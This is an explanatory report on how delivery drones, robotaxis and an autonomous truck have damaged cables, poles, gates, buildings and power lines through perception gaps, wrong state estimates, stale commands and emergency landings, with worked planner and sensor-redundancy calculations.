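At about 12:45 pm on 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone in Waco, Texas, hit an overhead internet cable while climbing away from a backyard delivery. According to The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*, the cable caught one of the drone's six propellers, the motors shut down, and the drone made a controlled descent. Thubron's *Amazon drone cuts internet cable in Texas, triggering FAA investigation* describes a video of the drone severing the cable as it tried to fly away. Amazon had begun commercial deliveries in Waco that month.

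An Amazon spokesperson said the incident "was not a crash". The company paid for the repair, apologised to the customer and reported the incident to the FAA itself. It told Fox Business that there had been no "widespread" internet outages (*Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*, 2025), though the household served by the severed cable probably lost its connection until the cable was repaired. The FAA opened an investigation, but no finding has come to light. FLYING reported that the NTSB called the incident a "non-action event" and did not investigate.

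The crash in Huntington Woods, Michigan, happened a year and two days later and did more damage. Jim Brennan, the customer, was watching from his yard and realised that the drone was underneath a wire. "It's going to come up under that wire. And it did," he said in an interview that CNN quoted. The drone had not detected the wire. It then hit the neighbour's garage and became entangled in power lines, according to the FAA's preliminary report, which Mint quoted. Amazon told CBS News that the drone had "landed on a resident's shed". The garage's owner found lifted shingles and a gap at the peak of the roof where rain could get in. Residents nearby temporarily lost internet access, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did an Amazon drone crash in Huntington Woods, Michigan?* (2026), which drew on NBC News.

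When Amazon unveiled an earlier drone in 2019, it called wire detection "one of the hardest challenges for low-altitude flights" and said that its drones could recognise and avoid wires on the way into and out of a customer's yard. Amazon's claim for the MK30 is narrower, covering the delivery descent but not mentioning the climb. The obstacle tests it described in 2025 also focused mostly on what is below the drone. Both cables were above the drone when it started to climb, so cameras that face only downward could not have detected them. Amazon has not said whether the MK30 has upward-facing cameras.

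Thubron wrote that Amazon had suggested the Waco drone failed to recognise the cable because it was so thin. That would make the crash a perception failure, and also an AI error if the wire detector was a trained network. The cable was probably also missing from the obstacle record, since a correct record should have kept the drone away from it. In that case, wrong data was a second cause. But Thubron was paraphrasing Amazon, and no investigator has published a cause for either crash.

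These cables were close to the drones, which makes even a thin cable easier to see. The MK30 drops packages from about 13 ft, so a cable 20 ft above the ground would be only about 2 m above the hovering drone. If the cable was 10 mm thick, an upward-facing camera with the resolution used earlier would show it almost six pixels wide before the drone began to climb. The true heights and thicknesses are unknown, but if they were close to these figures, the direction of the cameras mattered more than their resolution.

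Both drones had just descended past the height of the cable without hitting it, so retracing that path exactly should have been safe. They may have moved sideways on purpose, drifted in the wind, or passed so close to the cable on the way down that a small position error on the way up was enough to cause a collision. The flight paths would show which, but neither is public. A rule that drones must leave the way they came in could be followed without a wire detector, but the position error would have to be smaller than the gap between the drone and the cable.

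Customers could help by reporting overhead wires before their first delivery. Amazon asks them to keep about 10 ft of open space for the drone, but a cable can still run above clear ground.

Amazon's claim that incidents are "extremely rare" may be true per flight. Amazon says it made hundreds of thousands of deliveries in 2026, and the only widely known cable strike among them happened in Huntington Woods. One event is too few to estimate a rate. But if one in every 200,000 deliveries hit a cable, there would be a strike about every 33 days at Amazon's current volume, and the company is still expanding.

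### When the planner accepts a collision

A perfect detector would not prevent every impact, because the planner also has to treat each object as worth avoiding. In the simplified planner described earlier, each path has a total cost that includes a term for risk. That term can be split into the chance of hitting each object and the harm that a collision with it would do:

$$C = B + \sum_i P_i H_i$$

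Here $B$ covers time, energy and comfort, $P_i$ is the probability that the path leads to contact with object $i$, and $H_i$ is the harm from that contact. Some objects must have a low $H_i$. A robotaxi drives through steam and over leaves, and it would keep stopping in traffic if it treated every plastic bag as a solid obstacle.

Suppose a robotaxi is pulling over in an alley, and a pole stands in the most convenient spot. Stopping there has a base penalty of 3, and stopping a little further on has a base penalty of 8. The car is certain to hit the pole on the first path and cannot hit it on the second.

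| Harm assigned to the pole | Cost of stopping at the pole | Cost of stopping further on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,003 | 8 | The car drives on and misses the pole |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | The car drives into the pole |

The object list includes the pole at its exact position in both cases. The car hits the pole whenever the harm is below 5, because driving on then carries a higher penalty than the collision.

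### The pole in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, according to Wessling (2024), in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*. The vehicle was on its way to collect a passenger. The poles lining the alley stood at road level rather than on a kerb. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo responded with a software recall, which is a formal defect report to NHTSA that the company remedies with new software or maps. It covered all 672 of its driverless vehicles. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company wrote that a collision with a pole or similar permanent object could occur if four conditions were all true:

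1. The object stood inside the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge separating it from the driveable surface.
2. The perception system had assigned the object a low damage score.
3. The object was in the vehicle's intended path, for example because the vehicle was pulling over.
4. There were no other objects near the pole that the vehicle would react to and avoid.

Waymo did not define "damage score" or publish its planner, but the simplified planner shows why all four conditions would be necessary. A low damage score corresponds to the harm value of 2. A hard road edge is a line that the car must not cross, so adding one to the map might add 1,000 to the penalty for stopping at the pole, whatever the pole's damage score. If the car's path did not lead to the pole, the probability of contact would be zero. If a rubbish bin with a harm value of 50 stood beside the pole,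 the penalty for stopping there would be 55, and the car would avoid the pole only because it was avoiding the bin.

A fault like this can stay hidden. The recall covered software and maps going back to 17 March 2022, more than two years before the crash. In that time, vehicles may have passed many underrated poles without hitting them because of a kerb, a parked car or a different stopping place.

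Waymo changed both the software and the map:

| Condition | What removed it |
|---|---|
| No hard road edge on the map | Map update, in use on every vehicle by 6 June 2024 |
| Low damage score | Software update, installed between 29 May and 3 June 2024 |
| Object in the intended path | Nothing, since vehicles still have to pull over |
| No other object nearby | Nothing, since this depends on the surroundings |

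In the filing, Waymo wrote only that the software update improved the response to poles, but Wessling reported that it corrected the low damage score. Either update alone would have prevented this crash, and each can prevent some crashes that the other would miss. If the map lacked the edge beside one alley pole in 50 and the software gave too low a damage score to one pole in 200, both would fail at one pole in 10,000 if the errors were independent. They might not be, because a pole in an unusual position may be hard both to map and to score.

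The filing is evidence of two causes, a missing edge in the map and a perception error that produced the score. It is less clear whether the perception error was an AI error, because Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank. The score could have come from a trained network or from a table that engineers wrote by hand. The filing mentions some damage to the vehicle but none to the pole, so the case is better evidence of how a planner can accept a collision than of harm to infrastructure.

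### Chains, gates and barrier arms

Eight days before the Phoenix crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's driving software because of 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. Some of the vehicles hit gates and chains, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024). These objects can be hard to detect for some of the same reasons as cables. A chain across a driveway may be only about a centimetre thick, and a gate made of bars is mostly gaps, which a laser pulse can pass through.

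But thinness may not explain all the collisions. In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA told Waymo that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". It also asked Waymo to state, for each incident, whether the vehicle had detected a potential or actual collision. The answers would help to show whether the vehicles failed to detect the objects or detected them and made a bad decision.

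In its later recall, Waymo did not publicly state how many collisions happened because a vehicle failed to detect an object and how many happened because it detected the object but failed to avoid it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 vehicles and listed 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. The company attributed them either to the way its vehicles had detected the object or to "how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection". It again left the cause field blank.

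Gates create a problem for the planner that poles do not, because gates open. A barrier arm at a car park usually rises while a car waits in front of it, and a vehicle whose planner never expected this would never get in. Suppose the planner gives hitting the arm a high harm value of 1,000 but estimates only a 0.4% chance that the arm will still be down when the car arrives. Driving forward then has a total penalty of 7, made up of a base of 3 plus 4 for risk. Going elsewhere has a penalty of 8, so the planner chooses to drive forward. If the estimate is wrong and the arm stays down, the car hits an object that it had both detected and rated as harmful to hit.

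Waymo said it was already working on the problem when NHTSA's investigation began. Its remedy was a software release dated 7 November 2024, which reached the whole fleet by 26 December. Waymo said the release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gave no figure. The last of the 16 collisions occurred on 11 December, during the rollout, and it is unclear from the filing whether that vehicle already had the new release.

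NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025. By then it had 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to the consumer website CarComplaints in *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. These totals cover many kinds of traffic violations and collisions, so they do not show how many gates Waymo's vehicles hit. In *NHTSA closes Waymo investigation* (2025), the law firm Husch Blackwell described the outcome as a finding of "no systemic safety violations" and pointed to the two recalls as Waymo's response.

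That same month, more than half a year after the new software had reached the whole fleet, a Waymo vehicle in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a car park entrance. It then moved forward and hit the arm at 2 mph, according to the crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The vehicle must have detected the arm to stop for it. Either the perception software then wrongly classified the arm as open, or the planner moved the vehicle forward although the arm was still on its list of detected objects.

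## Wrong readings of the machine's own state, and outdated commands

A machine with a perfect list of the objects around it can still hit one if it has the wrong figure for its own height, position or direction. It can also carry out a command that made sense when a computer sent it but no longer does. Either way, its action would be right at another time or place. In December 2024, for example, two Amazon drones switched off their motors about 200 ft above the ground, a step meant for after landing.

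### How a drone works out its height

No single sensor measures height well in all conditions. A barometer works in rain and darkness, but its reading drifts as the weather changes. A satellite receiver's height reading can be wrong by several metres. A downward-facing lidar is accurate to a few centimetres, but it measures the distance to whatever reflects its pulses, which may be a bush or a raindrop instead of the ground. Accelerometers respond within milliseconds, but software has to add up their readings over time to get a height, so small errors accumulate.

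When software merges two readings $h_1$ and $h_2$ with expected errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, giving the more precise one more weight, the combined height is

$$\hat{h} = \frac{h_1/\sigma_1^2 + h_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Suppose the drone is 66 m up. The barometer correctly reads 66 m, with an expected error of 2 m, but the lidar reads 0 m, with an expected error of 5 cm. The formula gives the lidar 1,600 times the weight of the barometer, so the combined height is 4 cm, with an expected error of 5 cm. The software's calculation therefore makes it almost certain that the drone is on the ground.

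The arithmetic is right, but the 5 cm applies only when the lidar is measuring the ground. Many programs therefore compare each reading with a prediction before using it. If the drone was at 66 m a tenth of a second ago, a reading of zero would mean it had descended at about twice the speed of sound, so the software can safely discard the reading. This check is weaker against a false reading that persists. The earlier estimate might have been the wrong one, so some programs are designed to eventually accept a reading that keeps coming back.

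Landing detection usually relies on several signs, such as a height near zero, no vertical movement, and motors producing too little thrust to hold the drone up. Once the software registers a landing, it should stop the motors quickly, because spinning propellers can tip the drone over or injure someone. If it mistakenly registers a landing at 66 m and stops the motors, the drone falls for about 3.7 seconds and hits the ground at roughly 80 mph, ignoring air resistance.

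Much smaller errors matter when a drone flies close to obstacles. In *Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system*, Karhunen, Hakala and colleagues (2025) flew a small drone along 60-metre courses through spruce forest in Helsinki. At the end of two of the flights, the software's height estimates were 1.00 m and 0.98 m, but the drone's true height differed by about 30 cm. The software treated the drone as level at take-off, although the drone sometimes started on a slope. A tilt of 0.3 degrees produces a 30 cm error over 60 m and would produce a 5 m error over a kilometre. Measuring the direction of gravity before each take-off solved the problem.

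### The two shutdowns at Pendleton

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software for its MK30 drones at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. One drone dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to its landing pad and cut power to all six propellers at 217 ft. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 ft, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carried Bloomberg's reporting. DroneDJ reported that one of them caught fire on impact. Both fell on Amazon's test site, and the only known damage was to the drones, but the same fault over a town would drop an aircraft weighing almost 80 pounds on whatever was below.

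Bloomberg, which had reviewed NTSB documents on the crashes, reported that faulty lidar readings led the software to register a landing, and that a software update had made the sensors easier for rain to confuse. DroneDJ (2025) added that the update had made the lidar more sensitive, which suggests how rain could have caused the false readings. A lidar pulse takes about 0.44 microseconds to travel 66 m to the ground and back, but only 2 nanoseconds to reach a raindrop 30 cm below the sensor and return. The raindrop's echo is faint enough for a less sensitive lidar to ignore, but a more sensitive one may record it as ground 30 cm away.

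But it is unclear whether it was raining. Bloomberg wrote that the drones were flying through light rain, whereas FLYING reported that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The probable cause, as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", with no mention of rain. Both accounts could be true if the NTSB took its weather data from a station that missed a light shower. If something other than rain caused the lidar's error, a fix that only filters out raindrops might not work. The role of the software update is not in dispute, and no account mentions a machine-learned component, so on the public evidence the cause was a conventional software or sensor error.

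Amazon suspended its delivery service on 17 January 2025 but said that the Pendleton crashes were "not the primary reason". "We expect incidents like these to occur in those tests," it said in a statement quoted by Drone News Africa. That is a reasonable defence of a test programme, which is meant to find such faults away from the public, but it does not cover the dust problem that Amazon gave as a reason for the suspension. Amazon discovered that problem after flying in Arizona, where it was already delivering to customers. On 21 February, another MK30 suffered substantial damage at Pendleton in a test of its emergency landing function, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). The FAA approved Amazon's changes to the altitude-sensing system on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April.

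### The missing landing switches

As well as lidar, the MK30's predecessor, the MK27, used two squat switches to detect the ground. These were metal prongs under the aircraft that moved inwards when it touched down. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 registered a landing only if at least two of these three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. Three people told Bloomberg that a backup of this kind might have prevented the Pendleton crashes.

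If the MK27 worked as described, they are probably right. The lidar would have indicated that the drone was on the ground, but both switches would have indicated that it was in the air, so the motors would have kept running.

Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the reporting "misleading" and said it was "irresponsible" to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the switches, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessors, and that regulators had reviewed and validated the design.

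Switches can fail too. If mud or ice held both of them in, they would outvote a correct lidar reading and the drone would shut down in mid-air. Amazon also had less need for switches on the MK30, which drops packages from the air, than on the MK27, which it designed to be able to land in customers' yards. But the MK30 still has to land at its base, as the first drone was about to do.

In her reply, Kudrna also did not say when Amazon replaced the function of the switches. If the replacement was already in place on 16 December, it failed twice in four minutes. If Amazon added it later, the two drones had neither the switches nor a substitute. The second possibility fits better with her statement to the New York Post that the company had incorporated "multiple sensor inputs" to stop false readings from causing future crashes, as reported in Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB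 releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. She declined to tell Bloomberg how the new system works.

An FAA document on the drone's noise describes its camera and avionics system as having redundancy. That redundancy helps less if the spare sensors can fail for the same reason as the main one.

### Common-cause failure

Suppose a drone has two height sensors, each of which falsely indicates the ground on one flight in 10,000, and it stops its motors in the air only if both do so together. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is

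$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

Now suppose that some of the failures have a cause that affects both sensors at once, such as a software error. If $p$ is the failure rate of each sensor and $\beta$ is the share of its failures that come from the common cause, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

The table applies this to Amazon's figure of almost 6,000 deliveries a day.

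| Share of failures with a common cause | Both sensors fail | At 6,000 flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 flight in 100 million | Once in 46 years |
| 1% | About 1 in 1 million | Every five and a half months |
| 10% | About 1 in 100,000 | Every 17 days |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | Every 40 hours |

Even if 90% of the failures are independent, the probability that both sensors fail is a thousand times the product of their individual failure probabilities. A third sensor of the same type would hardly help, because a common cause would disable all three.

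Two sensors can fail together more often than they would by coincidence, even if they share no defect. Suppose it rains on one flight in 100, and each sensor independently fails on one rainy flight in 100 but never in dry weather. Each sensor then fails once in 10,000 flights overall, but both fail together once in a million flights, a hundred times as often as if rain had no effect. If a software update raises each sensor's failure rate in rain to one flight in two, each sensor fails 50 times as often, but both fail together 2,500 times as often, or on one flight in 400. An engineer who tested the update only in dry weather would see no change.

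A lidar is therefore best paired with a sensor that works on a different principle, such as a barometer. Rain and dust can produce false lidar echoes, but neither makes a barometer at 217 ft read zero. A rule that the motors must not stop unless the barometer roughly agrees with the lidar would be easy to write and need no new hardware on a drone that already carries a barometer. This rule would not protect against an error in the program that reads both sensors.

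Drones that run the same software in the same weather can fail together, as several copies of one sensor can. At Tolleson's maximum of 469 flights a day, spread over eleven hours, about 20 drones would land during a half-hour shower. An operator can limit the losses by installing an update on a few drones first, after regression tests have checked that it still handles everything the old software did. Grounding the fleet after the first crash would help less than it would have in Tolleson, because drones already in the air still have to land.

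### Two drones that hit buildings

In February 2026, an Amazon MK30 drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. Ryan reports in *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* that a resident who was filming it said it seemed to move slowly towards the building before fragments fell. The wreckage smoked, but officials found no fire and only minimal damage to the building, which Amazon was arranging to repair. Ryan gives no cause for the crash, which Amazon was still investigating when he wrote. It was the second MK30 incident in Texas within three months, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas*.

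A wall is much easier to detect than a cable, and an apartment building should be in any obstacle record. At low speed, the drone also needed little room to stop. An error in the drone's own position is therefore a plausible cause, but a gust of wind, a perception failure or a faulty motor could also explain the collision. The flight log would help to narrow down the cause. If the last recorded position is several metres short of the wall, the drone probably had its own position wrong. If it is at the wall, the software had the right position and the fault was elsewhere.

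A piloted Norwegian Coast Guard drone crashed into a building in Harstad harbour on 1 March 2026. The crew of the docked ship KV Heimdal had flown the drone, a Skyranger R70, eight times without trouble. On the next flight, it accelerated over the dock, stopped responding to the pilot, and flew along the building before hitting it. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on military aviation incident involving a Skyranger drone* (2026) attributes the loss of control to "combined environmental impacts" in the area and to testing insufficient to find the drone's weaknesses. The English summary does not name the environmental impacts or describe the damage to the building.

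Harbours are difficult places for a drone's sensors because steel hulls can distort a compass, walls reflect satellite signals, and ships carry powerful transmitters. A compass error could make a drone accelerate by itself, even if every other part worked. If the wind pushes a drone a metre east while it is holding its position, the controller pushes it back west. But if the compass is wrong by an angle $\theta$, a fraction $\cos\theta$ of that push goes west. With an error of 30 degrees, the fraction is 87%, and the drone still gets back. At 120 degrees it is −50%, so the correction moves the drone further away, and the controller pushes harder as the gap grows. It is unknown whether anything like this happened in Harstad.

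Eight successful flights were weak evidence that the drone was safe there. A drone with a 30% chance of losing control on each flight would still have about a 6% chance of completing eight in a row. The authority concluded that buyers should test drones in operation before acquiring them and not rely only on a supplier's declaration of conformity, which states that the product meets the requirements.

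### Old commands in a forest

In the Helsinki experiments, a wrong estimate often led to an outdated command. The drone's planner first searched a three-dimensional grid for the shortest obstacle-free route. A second program, the solver, then calculated commands for the next 1.5 seconds that would follow the route and keep the drone inside a corridor of free space. Sometimes no commands could do both, so the software used the commands from the last successful calculation.

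This is sensible for a moment, because the last calculation already covered the next 1.5 seconds. It becomes dangerous if the solver keeps failing. At 2 m/s, the drone flies 3 m in 1.5 seconds, and the denser of the two forests had about 2,220 trees per hectare, or roughly 2 m between neighbouring trees.

The solver could fail even when the drone was in open air. The software added a 0.4 m margin around every obstacle, and if the drone drifted into the margin, the software treated it as inside the tree. No route could start from there, so the solver failed, and the old commands then steered the drone into the real tree. The propellers also blew leaves into the air, and the lidar recorded them as solid obstacles around the drone. The largest cause of long solver failures was the route search, which could jump to a completely different direction each time it ran.

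Karhunen and colleagues flew 33 times with the original software and 60 times with a revised version. They attributed the failed flights to four causes:

| Cause of failure | Original, 33 flights | Revised, 60 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a route too close to a tree | 4 | 2 |
| Cloud of leaves | 2 | 10 |
| Invalid numbers in the commands | 5 | 0 |
| Unstable flight after long solver failures | 6 | 4 |
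| Total | 17 | 16 |

The totals understate the improvement because half of the later flights had a target speed of 2 m/s, which the original software never achieved. At 1 m/s, successful flights rose from 16 of 30 to 27 of 30. Leaves caused all three remaining failures at that speed.

In a failure similar to the one at Pendleton, an error in calculating the drone's corridor produced commands containing invalid numbers, and the flight controller turned the motors off. In the revised software, the same error triggers an emergency stop, which sets the drone's target to its current position and its target speed to zero. That eliminated these crashes. The drone also stops if the route search takes longer than 0.1 seconds. Most stops were short, but they added up to 26 seconds in one flight.

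The revised planner also favours routes close to the previous one, which made solver failures rarer. But long solver failures caused four crashes, all at 2 m/s. Karhunen and colleagues describe emergency stops for slow route searches and invalid numbers, but none for a solver that keeps failing. They therefore describe no limit on how long the drone can follow old commands. The route search and the solver are both conventional software, so these crashes were not AI errors.

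### The TuSimple truck

An outdated command may have steered a truck into a highway barrier. In April 2022, an autonomous truck that TuSimple was testing on Interstate 10 near Tucson, Arizona, veered left and hit the concrete median, according to Construction Equipment's *Autonomous Truck Crashes on I10 During Test Run* (2022). The Wall Street Journal obtained an internal company report on the crash, and the AI Incident Database reproduces the newspaper's account. According to that account, someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the driving system before engaging it, and the system carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old, long enough for a truck travelling at 65 mph to cover 2.7 miles.

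TuSimple blamed the two people in the cab for re-engaging the system without completing all the necessary steps. It said there was no property damage and the truck had only a minor scrape, according to FCCR's *Autonomous Truck Crash Draws FMCSA, NHTSA Attention*. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the safety driver took over the steering after a tyre and a body panel had touched the barrier. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the Wall Street Journal that blaming the operators was misleading.

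The researchers have the better argument. If the operators had completed every step, the truck would probably have avoided the barrier, so human procedure was one cause. But the truck would probably also have avoided it if the software had deleted the old command, as the internal report said it should have. TuSimple's own explanation included a further software fault. It said that the driving system was not functional at the time because its computer had not been initialised. A system in that state should not be able to turn the steering wheel, whatever the people in the cab do. These accounts show no sign of an AI error, since the problem was a stored command and not a misread road.

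### Time stamps, expiry and safe defaults

A control computer can reject old commands if each one has a time stamp and a lifetime. It obeys a command only if

$$t_{\text{now}} - t_{\text{reading}} \le \tau$$

where $t_{\text{reading}}$ is the time of the sensor reading behind the command and $\tau$ is the lifetime. The time of the reading matters more than the time the command was ready. If a planner takes a second to process an image and then stamps its command with the current time, the command looks new but relates to where the machine was a second ago.

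A command's lifetime has an upper and a lower limit. At 2 m/s, the forest drone could cross its 0.4 m margin in 0.2 seconds, so a cautious designer would not let commands last longer than that. But if new commands arrive every 0.1 seconds, a shorter lifetime would make the drone stop between them. At 4 m/s both limits are 0.1 seconds, and the designer has to slow the drone down, widen the margin or calculate commands faster.

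Time stamps work only if the computers' clocks agree. If the receiving clock is a second slow, a command that is a second old looks new. Engineers therefore often add a watchdog, a timer that restarts whenever a command arrives and triggers a fallback if it runs out. A watchdog detects only that commands have stopped arriving, so it would not have helped the forest drone if the planning computer kept sending old commands at the normal rate.

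Even a recent command can be outdated. When a driver takes over from an autonomous truck and later hands control back, everything the software planned before the takeover is obsolete, even if only half a second has passed. The software can number each period of automatic driving and reject commands that carry an earlier number. Either this check or a one-second limit on the age of commands would have stopped the TuSimple truck from carrying out an outdated command to turn.

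The machine also needs something safe to do when it has no valid command. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is. A truck on a highway should stay in its lane and slow down, because stopping abruptly could cause a rear-end collision. Cutting a drone's power is safe only on the ground, so the software should require strong evidence of a landing before it allows the motors to stop. Hovering is safer in the air, but it drains the battery and depends on the drone's estimate of its own position. If that estimate has failed, the drone has to come down without knowing exactly what is beneath it.

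## Emergency landings and stops that cause damage themselves

An emergency manoeuvre can work as designed and still cause damage, because it often ends in a place that nobody has checked. In 2022, a drone in Queensland made a controlled landing on a power line, and about 2,000 customers lost electricity.

### The steps of an emergency manoeuvre

The software first has to detect a fault. On Amazon's MK30 drone, a separate computer monitors the main flight-control program. Amazon says that if this computer detects an anomaly, it can transfer control to a backup controller and send the drone home. *Robust Evacuation for Multi-Drone Failure in Drone Light Shows* (Park, Mok and Au, 2026) lists the triggers in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, including a lost radio signal, low battery voltage, a lost satellite position and excessive vibration. Engineers have to set a threshold for each trigger.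 A more sensitive threshold leaves more battery for finding a good place to land, but causes more unnecessary landings, each with its own risk.

The software then chooses a response. Four of those available in ArduPilot can each endanger a structure:

| Response | What it requires | How it can cause damage |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch site | Enough battery and a correct position | The direct route may cross structures that the planned route avoided |
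| Hover | A correct position | The battery runs down and the drone has to land anyway |
| Land | Working motors | The drone comes down on whatever is beneath it |
| Stop the motors | Nothing | The drone falls |

Amazon calls its version a Safe Contingent Landing and describes it as a planned capability. Amazon lists sudden high winds, dust, emergency air traffic, a cell tower outage and multiple failures in redundant systems as possible reasons for one. A cell tower outage could be a common-cause failure that makes several drones land at once. At Tolleson's maximum rate, about seven drones would be in the air at any moment if each flight lasted ten minutes.

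The MK30 then searches for a clear place. It switches from forward to vertical flight and descends slowly while its cameras and radar scan for people, animals and obstacles. If a parked car is in the way, the drone looks for another spot nearby. Amazon gives buildings, poles and vehicles as examples of obstacles, but not wires.

The battery limits how far the drone can search. Suppose it is 150 ft up, moves sideways at 5 m/s, and then descends at 2 m/s, which takes about 23 seconds. With enough battery for 60 seconds of flight, the drone can reach any spot within 185 m. With enough for 30 seconds, it can reach only 35 m, and the area it can choose from is 28 times smaller.

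The last step of an emergency landing is to touch down and cut the power. A wire or a roof can hold a drone still well above the ground, so the usual signs of a landing conflict. Stopping the motors may let the drone slide off and fall, but leaving them running may let the propellers catch the wire.

A robotaxi that develops a fault has to choose where to stop. Braking immediately may protect a pedestrian but leave the car across a tram line. If the fault allows the car to roll another 20 m, it can often clear the rails.

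### Why empty ground can be the wrong place

Landing software rightly gives priority to avoiding people. Wing is a drone delivery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. According to Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*, its drones aim for areas less likely to have people or traffic, such as trees or fields. But power lines often cross such areas. Utilities keep buildings and tall trees away from their lines, so the strip beneath a line can look like a good landing place from above.

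One method of choosing a landing place comes from de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments*. A neural network labels every pixel in the image from a downward-facing camera, and each label has a risk value, such as 0 for grass, 1 for vegetation and 4 for people and vehicles. The software then picks the point $p$ with the lowest value of

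$$V(p) = \alpha R(p) + \beta L(p)$$

where $R$ is the risk at and around the point, $L$ is its distance from the centre of the image, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The software also remembers risks, so a piece of road where it has detected a car stays risky after the car has left.

Tests of the method used recorded video of real cities, with 100 trials for each setup. It succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials, compared with 45% to 86% for landing places picked at random. In one scene with moving obstacles, the success rate rose from 54% to 93%, but the search lengthened the average landing from 7 seconds to 17.

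A landing counted as a success if the same labelling software found no high-risk pixels within half a metre in the view from 30 m up. De la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues do not mention wires among the software's labels. If the software has no label for them, a drone that descended through a cable onto grass would count as a success.

The method also assumes that everything in the image lies on flat ground. Seen from 30 m up, a wire 10 m high and 10 m to one side lines up with ground 15 m to that side. Even if the software recognised the wire, it would initially mark the wrong strip of ground as risky.

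### The Wing drone at Browns Plains

On 29 September 2022, a Wing drone carrying a meal over Browns Plains, a suburb south of Brisbane, made what the company called a "precautionary controlled landing" and came to rest on an 11,000-volt power line. *Wing delivery drone crashes into power lines in Australia* (Wessling, 2022) reports that about 2,000 customers lost power for 45 minutes and 300 for three hours. The network operator, Energex, found no permanent damage and did not ask Wing to pay.

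Reports differ on whether the 300 customers nearest the drone were among the 2,000, so customers lost either about 2,200 or about 2,400 hours of supply in total. Those 300 accounted for roughly 40% of the total in either case.

The accounts also conflict on when and why the power went off. Energex's spokesman, Danny Donald, said that the drone landed at about 2 pm, was hit with 11,000 volts, caught fire and fell to the ground, which suggests an immediate outage. In a statement quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *Drone crash into powerline “cuts electricity supplies to over 2000 Brisbane residents”*, Wing said the outage came two hours later, "during the retrieval process". Digital Trends' *Oops! Drone delivery crash knocks out power for thousands*, citing Australia's ABC, reported that the crash did not interrupt the supply and that Energex switched it off afterwards to examine the damage. DroneXL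 attributed the outage to a short circuit that set the drone on fire some time after it landed.

Even Donald's remarks are hard to reconcile with each other. According to DroneDJ's *Wing delivery drone lands on electrical lines, cutting power in Aussie town* (2022), he told ABC the food was still hot in the delivery box when the crew arrived, but told The Age that the drone had "incinerated itself".

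Most of these details fit a single sequence of events. The drone landed at about 2 pm without interrupting the supply. Government Technology's *What high-tech device caused a large power outage in Australia?* quotes Energex as reporting "voltage tracking across the drone", meaning that current was creeping over a normally insulating surface. Tracking can char a surface until it conducts well enough to start a fire, so the fire may have started long after the landing. Energex then cut the power so its crew could work safely. In that case, the outage began at about 4 pm, and Wing and ABC were describing the same event. The hot meal fits only if the crew arrived well before the outage.

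The order of events affects which remedy would have helped. If the drone interrupted the supply itself, only a different landing place would have prevented the outage. If Energex switched the power off to retrieve the drone, a better-planned removal might have shortened the outage or confined it to fewer customers. Wing's statement is a weaker defence than it sounds, because Energex would have had no drone to remove if Wing's had not landed on its line.

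Wing did not give a reason for the landing at the time. In ESD News' *Fries with your blackout?*, Donald, who worked for the utility, guessed that the cause was an equipment malfunction or human error. A delivery drone can hardly cross a suburb without passing over a power line, and doing so at cruising height is harmless until the drone has to descend. It would therefore be more useful to know whether the landing software had the line in its obstacle record than why the drone was flying over it, as DroneXL asked. If the line was missing from the record, wrong data was part of the cause; otherwise, the software either did not use the record or had the drone's position wrong. The published accounts don't settle this, and they contain no evidence of an AI error.

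### Choosing a landing place by expected loss

A landing program can combine the risks to people and structures at a spot by multiplying the chance of hitting each object by the harm that would result, then adding up the results, as in the risk term of the simplified planner. The total is the expected loss of landing there. Suppose a drone can reach three spots, and its operator values the harm of hitting a person at $10 million and of touching a power line at $50,000. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

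| Spot | People | Property | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass under a power line | 0.01% × $10 million = $1,000 | 30% × $50,000 = $15,000 | $16,000 |
| Car park | 0.1% × $10 million = $10,000 | 5% × $5,000 = $250 | $10,250 |
| Clump of trees | 0.02% × $10 million = $2,000 | 100% × $2,000 = $2,000 | $4,000 |

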